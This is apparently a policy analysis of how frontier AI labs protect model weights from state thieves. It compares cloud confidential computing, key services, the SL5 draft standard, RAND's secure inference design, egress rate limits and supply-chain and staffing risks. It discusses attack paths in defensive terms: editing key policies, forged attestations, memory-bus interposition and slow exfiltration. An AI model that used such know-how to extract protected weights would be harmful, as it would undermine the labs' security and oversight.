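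The larger limitation is that the design covers only inference, not training. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also leave out the security of the connections between AI chips, and Nvidia's protected mode covers at most eight GPUs in one virtual machine. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips working together. Unless training also happens inside an enclave, a readable copy of the weights exists before step 1, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend destroying it once the encrypted version is ready. Few labs would want to destroy the readable copy of a model they are still improving, so they may have to protect their most valuable copy in other ways.

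The paper also does not establish that Anthropic runs Claude this way. Anthropic says it is "researching and building" the technology, and names weight security as one of the two main reasons to adopt it. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a LessWrong forum post, gave a probability of about 70% that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch such systems by mid-2027, which suggests that its author did not think they had done so yet.

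### Whom the lab still has to trust

How well the weights are protected depends heavily on where the lab keeps the key that decrypts them. The easiest choice is the cloud provider's key management service, but this removes much of the protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over a lab's administrator account at Amazon. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, edits the key's policy to give themselves permission, and decrypts the weights without accessing an enclave. The provider could do the same, since it runs the key service.

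A lab can avoid this by running the key service on its own machine. It then has to write software that checks attestations correctly, which is difficult, and protect a connection over an outside network. The lab can also create the key inside the enclave and never let it leave. RAND effectively requires this at SL4 and SL5, the levels meant to stop state attackers. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a machine needs to load the weights.

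A lab that distrusts its cloud provider could therefore control the keys from one well-guarded room and still use the provider's thousands of chips. This is much cheaper than building a data center campus. But once the key service releases a key, the lab relies on the enclave to protect the weights.

A lab that relies on an enclave has to trust the companies that made it. Amazon designs both Nitro's security hardware and the hypervisor that attests to what is running, so the attestation is of limited value to a lab worried about Amazon itself. An attacker inside Amazon could forge attestations by stealing the signing key or putting malicious code in the firmware. In Nvidia's system, the GPU carries a signing key that Nvidia installed at the factory, and the main processor has to be a suitable model from Intel or AMD. The cloud provider then attests to less, but the lab has to trust two chipmakers.

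Outsiders have trouble checking the chipmakers' work. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an academic study of Nvidia's confidential computing, calls the system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Chipmakers do find and fix flaws. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, for example, reports that the firmware of some recent processors is missing a check, which might let an attacker with administrator rights interfere with a protected virtual machine. AMD rated the flaw moderate and has released or scheduled fixes. But the enclave is supposed to keep out malicious administrators, so a lab has to install such fixes quickly or depend on a cloud provider to do it.

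The lab and the provider also need to trust how the program inside the enclave was built. If the provider compiles it, the lab can't be sure that the finished program matches the code it inspected, and the provider has the same problem if the lab compiles it. The best solution is for both to compile the same code separately and compare the results, which works only if compiling it always produces exactly the same output. The lab must also withdraw approval from old versions. Otherwise an attacker can start one with a known flaw, and the key service will still accept its attestation.

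A lab that moved to its own site would still have most of these dependencies, because it would buy the same chips with the same firmware. It would no longer depend on the provider's control plane, key management service or custom hardware, such as Nitro.

### People who can touch the machine

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that lets someone with physical access to a server's memory hardware defeat the encryption that protects data in use on current Intel and AMD server processors. Earlier attacks of this kind worked only on an older type of memory. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that their attack also breaks the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, because Nvidia's system relies on the protected virtual machines that Intel's and AMD's processors provide.

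The chipmakers don't dispute the result. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that the researchers compromised the confidentiality of encrypted data, and says AMD plans no fix because its product isn't designed to resist physical attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. Nvidia does aim to stop "basic" physical attacks, such as recording the data that passes between the processor and the GPU, but excludes "sophisticated" ones.

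A vendor that calls an attack out of scope doesn't promise protection against it, but may still provide some. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD describes another attack that requires physical access and is out of scope, but it began issuing fixes in December 2025.

For model weights, the result means that an enclave can't replace physical security. At SL4 and SL5, RAND calls for enclaves that protect against physical attacks, and a processor can't provide that protection by itself if its maker excludes those attacks from its threat model. Guards, cameras and rules about who may open a server have to provide the rest. In a rented cloud, the provider controls all of these, and the lab has to rely on what the provider and its auditors say about them.

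Another concern is that an attacker who can forge an attestation might get the key service to release a key to a machine outside the guarded building. A lab can reduce this risk by having its key service accept requests only from specific machines known to be inside.

Confidential computing is still worth having because a corrupt administrator at the provider might otherwise copy weights remotely, perhaps from another country. To get around it, the administrator has to reach the right server in person and work on it unnoticed, or recruit someone who can. That would stop many insiders acting alone. It would do less against a state that can place a trained technician in the building and spend years preparing, which is the kind of operation SL5 is meant to resist.

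### The intrusions into Microsoft's cloud

The best-documented theft by a state from a large cloud began in May 2023. A hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and that investigators link to the Chinese government, got into the email of 22 organizations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel with members from industry, describes what went wrong.

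Storm-0558 had obtained one of the keys Microsoft used to sign tokens, the digital passes that show a user has logged in, so the group could issue passes to itself. The key dated from 2016, and Microsoft had delayed its planned retirement in March 2021. It should have worked only for consumer accounts, but because of a second flaw, the email system for businesses and governments accepted it too. The group could therefore get into essentially any account in the world.

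The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the theft in June 2023, through an alert the department's own staff had written. The alert relied on a log that Microsoft provided only to customers who paid for a premium service. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the group had obtained the key, but by March 2024 it still didn't know which was right. The Board concluded that the intrusion "should never have occurred" and called Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It also found that other cloud providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked, so the failure is weaker evidence about Amazon or Google than about Microsoft.

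The intruders took email, which takes up much less space than a lab's weights. At a generous guess of one megabyte each, 60,000 emails come to 60 gigabytes, less than a twentieth of the 1.4-terabyte file of weights described earlier. A theft of weights should be easier to notice because of its size. But the group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, and in that time a thief could remove 1.4 terabytes at about 33 gigabytes a day. That is little enough to go unnoticed in the normal traffic of a busy data center unless somebody has set a limit on outgoing data.

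More importantly, Storm-0558 got in because Microsoft's systems accepted it as a legitimate user, so it didn't need to defeat a hypervisor or enter a building. A lab that lets any properly logged-in account read its weights would be exposed to the same kind of attack. Confidential computing with an outside key service would probably resist such an attack much better. A forged login might let the thief download the encrypted file, but the key service would still require an attestation from approved hardware before releasing the key. If the lab left the key with the provider, a thief posing as the lab's administrator might change the policy for releasing it.

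In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that a different state had reached sensitive corporate email, source code repositories and internal systems in a separate intrusion. The Board didn't investigate this intrusion, and its brief description concerns Microsoft's own systems, not the machines customers rent. The incident is therefore poor evidence that the attackers could have reached a lab's weights. It does show that a second state penetrated a hyperscaler's internal systems within about a year of the first, and the stolen source code could help attackers find flaws to use against customers later.

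Microsoft has since started the Secure Future Initiative to repair its security. Joyce, a member of the Board, reports in his comment *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that the company has made a significant effort to improve its basic security. He was writing only weeks after the review appeared, and his comment doesn't establish whether that effort worked.

Microsoft's record is also hard to compare with that of a lab running its own site. Microsoft is an enormous target, and a government panel examined its failure in public. A smaller company might never discover a similar theft, since even Microsoft learned of its breach from a customer.

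### Google as lab and cloud provider

Google DeepMind is part of a hyperscaler, so it doesn't have to trust an outside cloud provider with its weights, and no rival gains commercial insight from hosting it. An independent lab that built its own campuses would need many years to get as much control over its chips, buildings and software as Google has.

Google also has long experience with state attackers. In 2009, Operation Aurora hit more than two dozen companies, including Google. Security companies have linked the campaign to Storm-0558, the group that later broke into Microsoft's cloud.

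A company that owns all its infrastructure still faces insider threats, because a spy can recruit the employees who run the machines or those who train the models. Google also rents computing power to outside customers, including Anthropic, so it has to keep the programs they run in its data centers away from its own models.

Google aims for less security than this degree of control might suggest. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out how the company plans to handle severe risks from its most capable models. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April 2026 version, the standard for models that people could misuse is now "Security Level 2+". It adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. These attackers are close to those RAND assigns to SL3, but the standard doesn't extend to the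 state operations of SL4 and SL5.

Google has reserved its highest security level for much more advanced models. iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports that under the previous version, from September 2025, Security Level 4 applied to models that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI. Google DeepMind added that its security recommendations work only if the whole industry adopts them. This makes some sense, because a state that can't steal from Google may steal a similar model from a less careful lab, but that position also gives every lab a reason to wait for the others.

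These levels are targets for classes of models, and Google's actual defenses may be stronger or weaker. The commentary criticizes the framework for still relying on the company's own judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders. But if Google's standard for misuse risks doesn't extend to state attackers, even though Google has its own chips, buildings and cloud, then a lack of control over the site can't be the only thing limiting other labs' security. Strict security also costs money and slows research, and a lab that moves into its own data center will face the same tradeoff.

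## What protection does control of the site make possible?

The best security argument for labs having their own data centers is that some defenses against state attackers can't be added to a finished site at short notice. Walls that block radio signals have to be built with the data center. A chip that keeps its host computer from reading the model weights has to be designed with that feature years before delivery. A company that wants only thoroughly vetted technicians near its machines has to find and vet them first. A lab that helps plan a site can, at least in principle, order these defenses, but a lab that rents standard machines from a hyperscaler can't.

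### The SL5 standard

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft dated March 2026, describes such a site in detail. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart co-leads. About 100 specialists from AI labs, government and colocation companies work on the technical side. The acknowledged contributors include the security chiefs of OpenAI and Fluidstack and Anthropic's deputy security chief, although, according to the draft, they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

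The task force wants labs to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to put SL5 in place within six months of deciding to. The draft therefore covers only measures that take years to prepare. A lab could build the walls and order the chips now, then wait to impose the strictest working rules until it has a model that justifies them.

The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls published by NIST, the US government's standards institute. Many entries in the catalog contain blanks for each organization to fill in. One of them requires access control vestibules, small spaces between two interlocking doors, at locations the organization chooses. The overlay requires them at every entrance and exit of the protected area, with sensors to detect someone slipping in behind an authorized person. A lab that already follows the NIST catalog can see from the overlay what SL5 would add.

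The overlay has 43 controls from ten of the catalog's families. Eleven cover system and communications protection, and nine cover supply chains. The rest cover access control, configuration management, identification and authentication, physical protection, program management, personnel security, system and service acquisition, and system and information integrity. A lab would need many more controls than these. The task force plans to build the full standard on Impact Level 6 (IL6), a US Defense Department standard for handling secret information.

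Under the draft, every machine with access to protected models is on a network that has no outside connections. The network contains Weight Enclaves, which are isolated groups of machines that use the weights directly. These are much larger than the enclaves of confidential computing. Only tested and signed code may run in a Weight Enclave. Researchers can experiment more freely on the rest of the network, which may extend to offices in places such as San Francisco over encrypted links.

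The offices matter because leading engineers don't want to move to the desert to work beside a data center, as Thiergart said in 2025. But an office on this network needs the same kind of physical protection as the data center, so a lab would have to control more than one building.

### Walls, chips and technicians

The draft bases its building rules on ICD 705, which governs the rooms where US intelligence agencies handle their most sensitive material. The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, and the openings for power, cooling and fire suppression must not break it. The rules allow windows only where safety codes require them, and they ban wireless devices. Shielding blocks radio signals, and equipment on the power supply prevents attackers from learning about the computation through the power line. These measures counter the side-channel attacks whose practicality RAND's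 experts disputed in 2024.

Machines in a Weight Enclave also need racks shielded to weaken signals between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz by 100 decibels, so that only one ten-billionth of a signal's power gets out. The task force hasn't settled whether weaker shielding would be enough.

ICD 705 wasn't written for gigawatt data centers, which need far more power and cooling than secure offices. According to the draft, the rules may need updating for AI sites. The draft also leaves open how to isolate power and cooling systems that several protected areas share.

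The hardware rules are further from current practice. On Nvidia's recent chips, memory protection depends on the main processor. The SL5 draft instead requires the AI chip itself to control access to its memory, so that an attacker who has taken over the host computer can't override it. The chip must decrypt data only internally and encrypt it again before sending it out, even to a neighboring chip. It must also resist physical tampering and run only signed programs.

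Signed programs can still leak data if an attacker runs several harmless ones in a harmful order. According to the draft, the chip's firmware could guard against this by checking the order of operations, or the lab could combine many operations into one larger program and verify that it leaks nothing. Ascend-CC, an academic design from 2024, includes the firmware check and doesn't rely on the main processor for protection. Commercial chips still fall short of what SL5 needs, according to the draft.

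Chip companies have to add such features before they send a design to the factory. Owning a building gives a lab no say in Nvidia's designs, although placing large orders may give it some. Google and Amazon are better placed because they design AI chips themselves. OpenAI could ask for these features in the chips it is designing with Broadcom, though not for use at PORTS-Pike.

The draft sets out five sensitivity levels for staff. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected area unescorted, and two authorized people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including suppliers' technicians, needs an escort from the highest level throughout their visit, and the site must log what they do. Applicants fill in a long disclosure form modeled on the one for US security clearances. For the top two levels, the lab also interviews applicants and their references. It rescreens people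 every 13 months at the top level and every 18 months at the bottom one.

These rules would be hard to follow in a large cluster because machines fail constantly. A site would need many people at the top level, either to make the repairs or to watch others make them. If a landlord or cloud provider employs the technicians, it has to let the lab vet them and reject some.

Even with that right, a lab may fail to spot a well-prepared spy. The draft calls private vetting "inherently limited" and suggests labs may need government help. But Thiergart considers official clearances too slow for the industry, and many of the labs' technical staff aren't US citizens. The draft also questions whether labs can legally monitor employees closely enough in states such as California and Illinois. The staffing controls therefore probably offer less protection against a foreign intelligence service than their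 strictness suggests.

### RAND's inference data center

The second design, from RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), is for purpose-built SL5 sites that run finished models but don't train them. Inference needs less experimentation than training, so the designers can leave out much of the software and access that researchers want.

RAND's design relies first on strict partitioning, dividing the system into separate parts with few connections so that an attacker who gets into one doesn't automatically reach the rest.

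Data passes between parts through one-way links called data diodes. A simple optical diode has a light source at one end of a fiber and a sensor at the other. Software can't send anything backward through it because it has no hardware for doing so. A site that answers questions has to both receive and send data, so it needs at least one link in each direction. Weights could still leave through the outgoing link, so the site may still need a limit on how much data it sends.

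RAND also calls for formal methods, or mathematical proofs that a design meets its specification. It would use them for the protocols that carry data between parts of the system and for the components that most need to be trustworthy. The design keeps features to a minimum, partly because small components are easier to prove correct. Like Amazon's proof for Nitro, these proofs don't cover threats that the specification left out.

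RAND says the resulting site would be inconvenient, with limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. A model there probably couldn't search the web freely, and the lab couldn't keep changing the programs around it. RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use. The lab would presumably still serve most of its paying customers from other sites.

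RAND says that stakeholders can build these sites today with proven technology. Earlier assessments were less optimistic. RAND's 2024 study called SL5 "currently not possible". Nevo, that study's lead author, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* in 2025 that no existing facility or plan could both fully use frontier AI and defend it against the most capable states.

The narrower task explains part of the difference. A site that runs fixed software behind one-way links is much easier to defend than one where researchers train new models every day. RAND says the technology is ready, but its next step is detailed design and prototyping, so that claim has not yet been tested at a working site.

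### Limiting how fast data can leave

The SL5 draft requires a hardware limit on outbound data at the edge of each Weight Enclave, so that the limit holds even if nobody notices a theft.

To find how long a theft takes, divide the size of the file in bits by the rate. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to remove one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
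| 32 megabits per second | 2.9 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

At 1 megabit per second, a thief with six weeks of access, the length of time Storm-0558 had access to some mailboxes, would get only about 45% of a one-terabyte model file, and that part would not work as a model.

#### Sites that serve customers

The limit on outgoing data has to leave room for legitimate traffic. Suppose a site sends its customers a million tokens per second, at four bytes each. It needs 4 megabytes (32 megabits) per second for the answers alone. At that rate, a terabyte, about the size of the model's weights, can leave in under three days.

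A thief couldn't use the whole connection for long, because customers would stop getting answers. But demand varies over the day, and the limit has to allow for the peak. If average traffic is half the peak, the unused capacity could carry out a terabyte in just under six days. A busy site therefore has to compare outgoing data with the answers it has produced. If that check restricted a thief to 1% of the 32 megabits, the theft would take about 290 days. The SL5 draft includes this kind of accounting, along with monitoring for data hidden inside ordinary-looking output.

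The site can also send less data by removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the Weight Enclave, as the draft suggests. If reasoning made up nine-tenths of the tokens in the example, the limit on outgoing data could fall to 3.2 megabits per second, and stealing the weights would take 29 days.

Splitting the same traffic among ten sites would also reduce each site's limit to 3.2 megabits per second. But the lab would have ten copies of the weights to guard, and a thief who got into several sites could take a different part of the weights from each.

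The SL5 draft mostly avoids the problem of serving the public. Its isolated network has no publicly accessible parts, and the draft is meant mainly for a lab that has nearly automated its own AI research and gets much of a model's value from internal use. A lab that also wants to sell access to the same model has to keep a copy somewhere less isolated, and a thief would presumably target that copy. Thiergart asked in 2025 whether inference could continue at SL5 at all. RAND's design suggests that some could, with limited connections.

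#### Sites that only train

An egress limit suits a training site much better. The limit applies only to outgoing data, so the site can still take in huge training sets. It mainly needs to send out logs, measurements and test results, and a limit of 1 megabit per second allows nearly 11 gigabytes of those a day.

The finished weights have to leave the site if the lab wants to use them elsewhere. Under the draft, transfers above the limit go on encrypted physical drives, which shifts some of the risk from the network to the people who handle the drives and the keys.

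Training one model across several sites would be difficult under these rules. Each Weight Enclave has to be inside a single facility, and the enclaves can't connect directly over a network. The sites would have to exchange updates to the model, and a full update contains about one number per parameter, so without compression it is roughly as large as the weights. A data transfer limit strict enough to prevent theft of the weights would therefore block the updates too. The draft's only workaround, which is speculative, is for couriers to carry the updates between sites once a day. A lab that wanted to train at SL5 would thus have a security reason to prefer one large campus to several smaller ones.

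The draft doesn't set a number for the limit, since the right number depends on the attacker and the size of the model. It assumes that the protected models are much larger than the output that has to leave, and says that labs need other controls if they aren't.

#### Anthropic's limits

Anthropic has already used a weaker version of this control. The company's *Activating ASL3 Protections* lists more than 100 security controls that accompanied the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, including a rule that two people must authorize access to the weights, and "preliminary" limits on the rate of outgoing data. ASL-3 is a level in Anthropic's own safety policy, not one of RAND's levels.

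At that stage, the limits worked together with detection, because unusually heavy outgoing traffic could reveal a theft and let security systems block it. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until a thief would find it very hard to take the weights before someone noticed. It also reported that, as a side benefit, imposing the limits had forced it to work out how data was leaving its systems.

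Anthropic's full report, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), presents these measures as protecting model weights against non-state attackers, not against a determined state. The forum post *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security* quotes a passage from the underlying policy that also excludes insiders working for a state from its scope.

Anthropic introduced these limits six months before it announced its first data center plan, when it was still renting its computing power from cloud providers. Evidently, a lab can limit at least some of its outgoing traffic without controlling a site.

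### Which controls need a lab's own site?

None of the controls described here strictly requires owning the building. Ownership would mainly spare the lab from negotiating with other parties. A landlord usually wants access for repairs, and a tenant loses its shielded walls when the lease ends. But a lease can require escorts for the landlord's staff, and it can run for 20 years, as OpenAI's does at PORTS-Pike.

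It is harder to compare a lease with design rights to a contract with a cloud provider. The provider could build a campus for one lab and include shielded walls and racks, if the lab paid enough and asked before construction. The provider's network is more of a problem, because a cloud company normally manages its machines over its own connections, which a limit on the lab's traffic doesn't cover. Outgoing data is truly capped only if every line out of the protected area has a limit, including the provider's.

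Government cloud regions suggest that a provider will accept demanding conditions from some customers. The *SL5 Control Catalog* describes IL6 as the Defense Department's standard for cloud providers that work with secret information. The department can therefore impose strict controls without owning the provider's data centers. But it can also clear the provider's staff through the government's own vetting system, which a lab can't do. SL5 also adds controls that IL6 doesn't have, so meeting IL6 isn't enough to meet SL5.

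The table sorts the SL5 draft's controls by who has to run the site, based on what each control requires in practice. The draft itself doesn't sort them this way.

| Control | Least control of the site that could provide it | What the lab has to obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval for access to weights | Ordinary cloud | Nothing for its own staff; limits on the provider's administrators |
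| Confidential computing with the lab's own key service | Ordinary cloud | Machines that support it |
| Limit on the lab's own outgoing traffic | Ordinary cloud | Suitable network settings |
| Limit on every outgoing connection | Provider's campus for one lab, or a lease | The right to install and inspect equipment on every line out |
| Network with no outside connections | Provider's campus for one lab, or a lease | Management software that runs entirely inside the protected network |
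| Continuous walls, radio shielding and vestibules | Provider's campus for one lab, or a lease with design rights | A say in the design before construction |
| Shielded racks | Provider's campus for one lab, or a lease with design rights | A say over racks, power and cooling |
| Vetted and escorted site staff | Provider's campus for one lab, or a lease | The right to vet and reject the operator's employees |
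| Inspection of hardware before use | Ordinary cloud, if the provider agrees | The right to inspect, or proof that the provider has done so |
| Chips that control access to their own memory | No arrangement provides this by itself | A chip designer willing to add the feature |

Several of these controls depend on the lab deciding which people, programs and cables enter the protected area. If a provider granted all of this by contract, the lab would effectively control the site. The provider might reasonably refuse, because it would have to run that campus differently from all its others.

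The SL5 draft also leaves open whether a Weight Enclave needs its own rack, room or building. If a room is enough, a lab could fit the enclave inside a data center that someone else runs, which would weaken the case for leasing a whole campus. A separate building would be much easier to get through a lease or a dedicated campus.

OpenAI's design rights at Milam County cover only some of the measures in the table. They would probably let it ask for shielded racks and power conditioning, but it would need a separate agreement to vet SB Energy's technicians.

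### What exists so far

Many of the parts needed for this protection already exist separately. The United States has used the ICD 705 rules for secure rooms since 2010, and companies sell data diodes and network encryption devices. For links between sites, the SL5 draft calls for two such encryption devices in series, from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. Anthropic has used at least an early form of egress limits.

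Other parts are still mostly plans. The task force published its staffing levels in November 2025, but a lab would still need to find hundreds of vetted technicians. The chips described in the SL5 draft exist only as research designs or partial commercial versions. RAND's inference site hasn't reached the prototype stage, and no lab appears to have announced a site built to the SL5 draft. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a separate report, which found that existing data centers can't keep model weights from state attackers.

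Official standards are at an earlier stage. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (NIST, 2026), a July draft, analyzes threats and gaps and offers basic recommendations. NIST (2026) also put the SL5 overlay and a RAND standard for SL3 on a workshop agenda, but the overlay remains the task force's proposal. *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), examines how well common security standards fit AI training. Its test case is a data center with one tenant and one owner, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic are mostly getting sites with a landlord, an operator and sometimes a separate owner for the chips.

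The SL5 draft lets the lab's own chief security officer or site security manager certify that a finished site meets the standard. The task force lists as an open question whether such self-certification means much compared with government approval.

Nevo doubts that a highly secure AI data center will get built without government support. A company bears only part of the harm if a state steals or sabotages its model, and a lab that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that don't. He proposes small pilot sites for inference, followed by full-scale SL5 sites costing tens of billions of dollars. The government, rather than a lab or cloud provider, would own these best-protected sites and run them through public-private partnerships, as the Energy Department does with its national laboratories.

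Time to add such protection to the planned sites is limited. River Bend's first hall is due in spring 2027, so its wall design is probably settled. OpenAI could still include shielding and separate protected areas at Camellia, but it would have to decide before construction starts.

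## What weaknesses does running a new site add?

The months before a data center opens are the best time to build protection into it, but also the best time to tamper with it, because the walls are still open, outside workers come and go, and the permanent guards and technicians may not have started yet. A lab that moves from a hyperscaler's data center into a new one has to manage this period, and then run the site, without the habits a large cloud company has developed by opening many sites.

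A lab that stays in the cloud might well end up in a building as new as one it would run itself, because hyperscalers are building quickly too. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) cites analysts who expect hyperscalers' capital spending to pass a trillion dollars by 2027. Hyperscalers still have an advantage at new sites because they can transfer experienced staff from older ones and already know most of their suppliers.

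### Building in a hurry

*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), concludes that the AI data centers now being built are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. IAPS, a think tank, drew on input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. According to the paper, defenders neglect some attack techniques, including tampering with ordinary equipment, such as cables, cooling or power systems, before it is installed. The crew building a site has similar opportunities to tamper with equipment.

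Some contracts add to the hurry because a company loses money for every week that a security check takes. At PORTS-Pike, OpenAI pays only as finished capacity becomes available, so SB Energy earns no rent from a hall that is waiting for inspection. Anthropic may owe some suppliers money before its sites work.

Limiting how many people get near the rooms that will hold the servers may help more than vetting everyone. Suppose, to use made-up figures, that a project employs 2,000 construction workers and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working for a foreign intelligence service. If the chances are independent, the probability that the crew includes at least one spy is 1 − 0.999<sup>2000</sup>, or about 86%. Vetting that catches half of all spies lowers this to 63%. If the lab does no vetting but lets only 100 workers near those rooms, the chance that at least one of them is a spy is under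 10%.

A spy on the construction crew still has to plant a working device that nobody finds, so a theft is much less likely than a spy joining the crew. There seems to be no public case of a builder planting a device in an AI data center, though a successful attempt would probably stay secret.

A lab with design rights can plan for this, for example by having a small crew finish the protected rooms in a separate phase and inspect the walls before anyone closes them. *Data Center Security* (2026), a guide for developers by the law firm WilmerHale, recommends that before buying equipment and before commissioning (the final testing before a site opens), developers find out where the equipment comes from and who can control it.

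The controls for cooling and power need the same attention. WilmerHale's guide describes an October 2026 attack on the refrigeration controllers of hundreds of French supermarkets, which raised the temperature and forced the stores to throw away stock. A similar attack on a data center would be more likely to shut it down than to expose the weights. But suppliers may keep remote connections to the equipment they install, and IAPS points out that thieves can take weights out through a site's management networks as well as its main one. If a contractor sets up a connection for testing and nobody removes it, an attacker might use it to get around the site's egress limits.

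### The Gladstone study

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) is the most alarming public account of existing data centers. Its authors, the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, work at Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security. The study drew on 12 months of research and interviews with more than 100 people, including former special forces and intelligence officers, AI lab staff, and executives of companies that design and build data centers. In November 2024 the brothers toured a data center with former special forces operators. They later spoke to people responsible for security at sites that hyperscalers own and run.

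A data center is often well protected against one threat and open to another. One former special forces operator estimated that an attacker could destroy a key component of a $2 billion data center for less than $20,000. The site's head of security thought getting the facility running again would take at least six months and perhaps a year. But simple, cheap additions would stop the least expensive versions of the attack, according to one such operator.

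Such an attack is sabotage, so it mainly affects whether a lab can keep working, not whether a state gets the weights. It could do more harm to a lab with a few large campuses than to a hyperscaler, which can move work to more sites.

TIME reports that the brothers learned of an attack in which someone stole intellectual property from a top American technology company's AI data center, and of an attempt to disable a similar site. A former OpenAI researcher told them about two software flaws that together would have let someone copy OpenAI's model weights. OpenAI told TIME that such claims appeared outdated.

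The study's criticisms therefore apply to established operators as well as new ones. The brothers told TIME that the Stargate sites then under construction probably had the same weaknesses, so they didn't expect newer buildings to be safer by default.

Readers can't check much of this. Most of the sources are unnamed, and the public version blacks out how the attacks would work, so outsiders can't judge whether the $20,000 figure is realistic. A single tour is also weak evidence about data centers in general. It isn't clear who was responsible for the weaknesses at that site, because Harris and Harris say it contained hyperscalers' machines, while TIME says a top technology company operated it. Harris and Harris's broadest claim, that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American lab, rests largely on the judgment of unnamed former officials. Gladstone also has some commercial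 interest in the government taking the problem seriously.

Some outside experts share the general worry. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, told TIME that criminal gangs had already gained access to Nvidia's intellectual property by hacking, and that China's intelligence services are far more capable than those gangs.

The study's claim that old sites are hard to refit is more persuasive, because other researchers agree. An AI security expert told Harris and Harris that measures for SL4 would take at least 18 months to two years, and that SL5 would almost certainly require new buildings. IAPS also found that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start, and that some have to be.

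A new site therefore has an advantage over an old one, but only if its builder uses it. Harris and Harris recommend bringing in people who have carried out sabotage operations for a state while the site is still being designed. They also suggest building a small prototype, perhaps with eight GPUs, and having experts attack it before anyone builds the full version. A hyperscaler could do the same, but mostly only for its next building.

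### Parts from a rival state's factories

According to Harris and Harris, the overwhelming majority of transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that could provide a back door for sabotage. They have similar concerns about generators, backup power supplies and copper cables. Tampering with these parts could cut the power, but it wouldn't normally help an attacker reach the model weights.

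The baseboard management controller, the small computer that technicians use to control a server remotely, is a greater danger to the weights. It works even when the server is switched off, and it can read some of the firmware. The Taiwanese company ASPEED makes 70% of the world's chips for these controllers, according to Harris and Harris. They expect Chinese intelligence to target the company, but the public version of their study contains no evidence that it has succeeded.

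Nvidia's confidential computing keeps customers' data away from this controller, but it doesn't yet cover large training runs. FAI therefore recommends treating the network that links the controllers as one of the most sensitive in the building, because an attacker who takes it over could spread through the whole cluster. It also suggests vetting the companies that write the firmware, but buyers have little power to demand changes because only a few companies make AI hardware.

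Hyperscalers use many of the same parts, including ASPEED's controllers. They probably have somewhat more influence over suppliers because they buy more, and Amazon designs its own control hardware for Nitro. A lab that buys standard servers for its first site has to rely more on what the manufacturer tells it.

Shortages make it harder to be strict about the security of equipment. Harris and Harris report that many critical components are on back order for years, and RAND's *Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* finds that weak supply chains for electrical equipment can delay projects to power AI. A developer who has waited two years for a transformer will be reluctant to send it back because of a suspicious circuit board.

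Inspection helps, but it can miss some tampering. A former intelligence official told Harris and Harris that the only guaranteed defense was to control the whole supply chain, from mining the minerals to installing the parts. Neither a lab nor a hyperscaler can do that. A lab planning a new site could still adopt Harris and Harris's more modest proposals, such as requiring suppliers to disclose where their controller chips come from and buying from more than one source. The maintenance contracts should include these terms too, since the site will need replacement parts for as long as it operates.

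American law leaves much of this to the buyer. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, report that the Commerce Department drafted limits on selling Chinese equipment for American data centers, but the Trump administration shelved them early in 2026 to avoid antagonizing Beijing. (Shah is a former national security official at the department.) Some narrower bans exist. The Federal Communications Commission's list of prohibited equipment now covers certain foreign-made items used in data centers, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

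IAPS had recommended that governments identify which critical parts come from China and move their production to more trusted places. It proposed the shelved rule as one way to do this in the United States. Moving the factories would take years in any case, so sites due to open in 2027 or 2028 will mostly have to rely on the existing supply chain.

### New staff and young companies

AI data centers need many technicians because their hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to NIST. A new site has to hire much of its team at once, before anyone knows what normal behavior looks like there, while an established site can add people gradually to a team whose members know one another.

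A remote location can make hiring harder. Lee (2025) notes in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* that companies are building training sites in remote parts of states such as Iowa and Wyoming to be closer to power plants. Where few local people have the right skills, the operator may have to rely on traveling contractors.

Background checks can miss a lot about people who move around for work. One specialist told Harris and Harris that a criminal record in one American county may not turn up in a check after the person moves across the country. He was discussing the government's clearance process, and a private company usually has less information.

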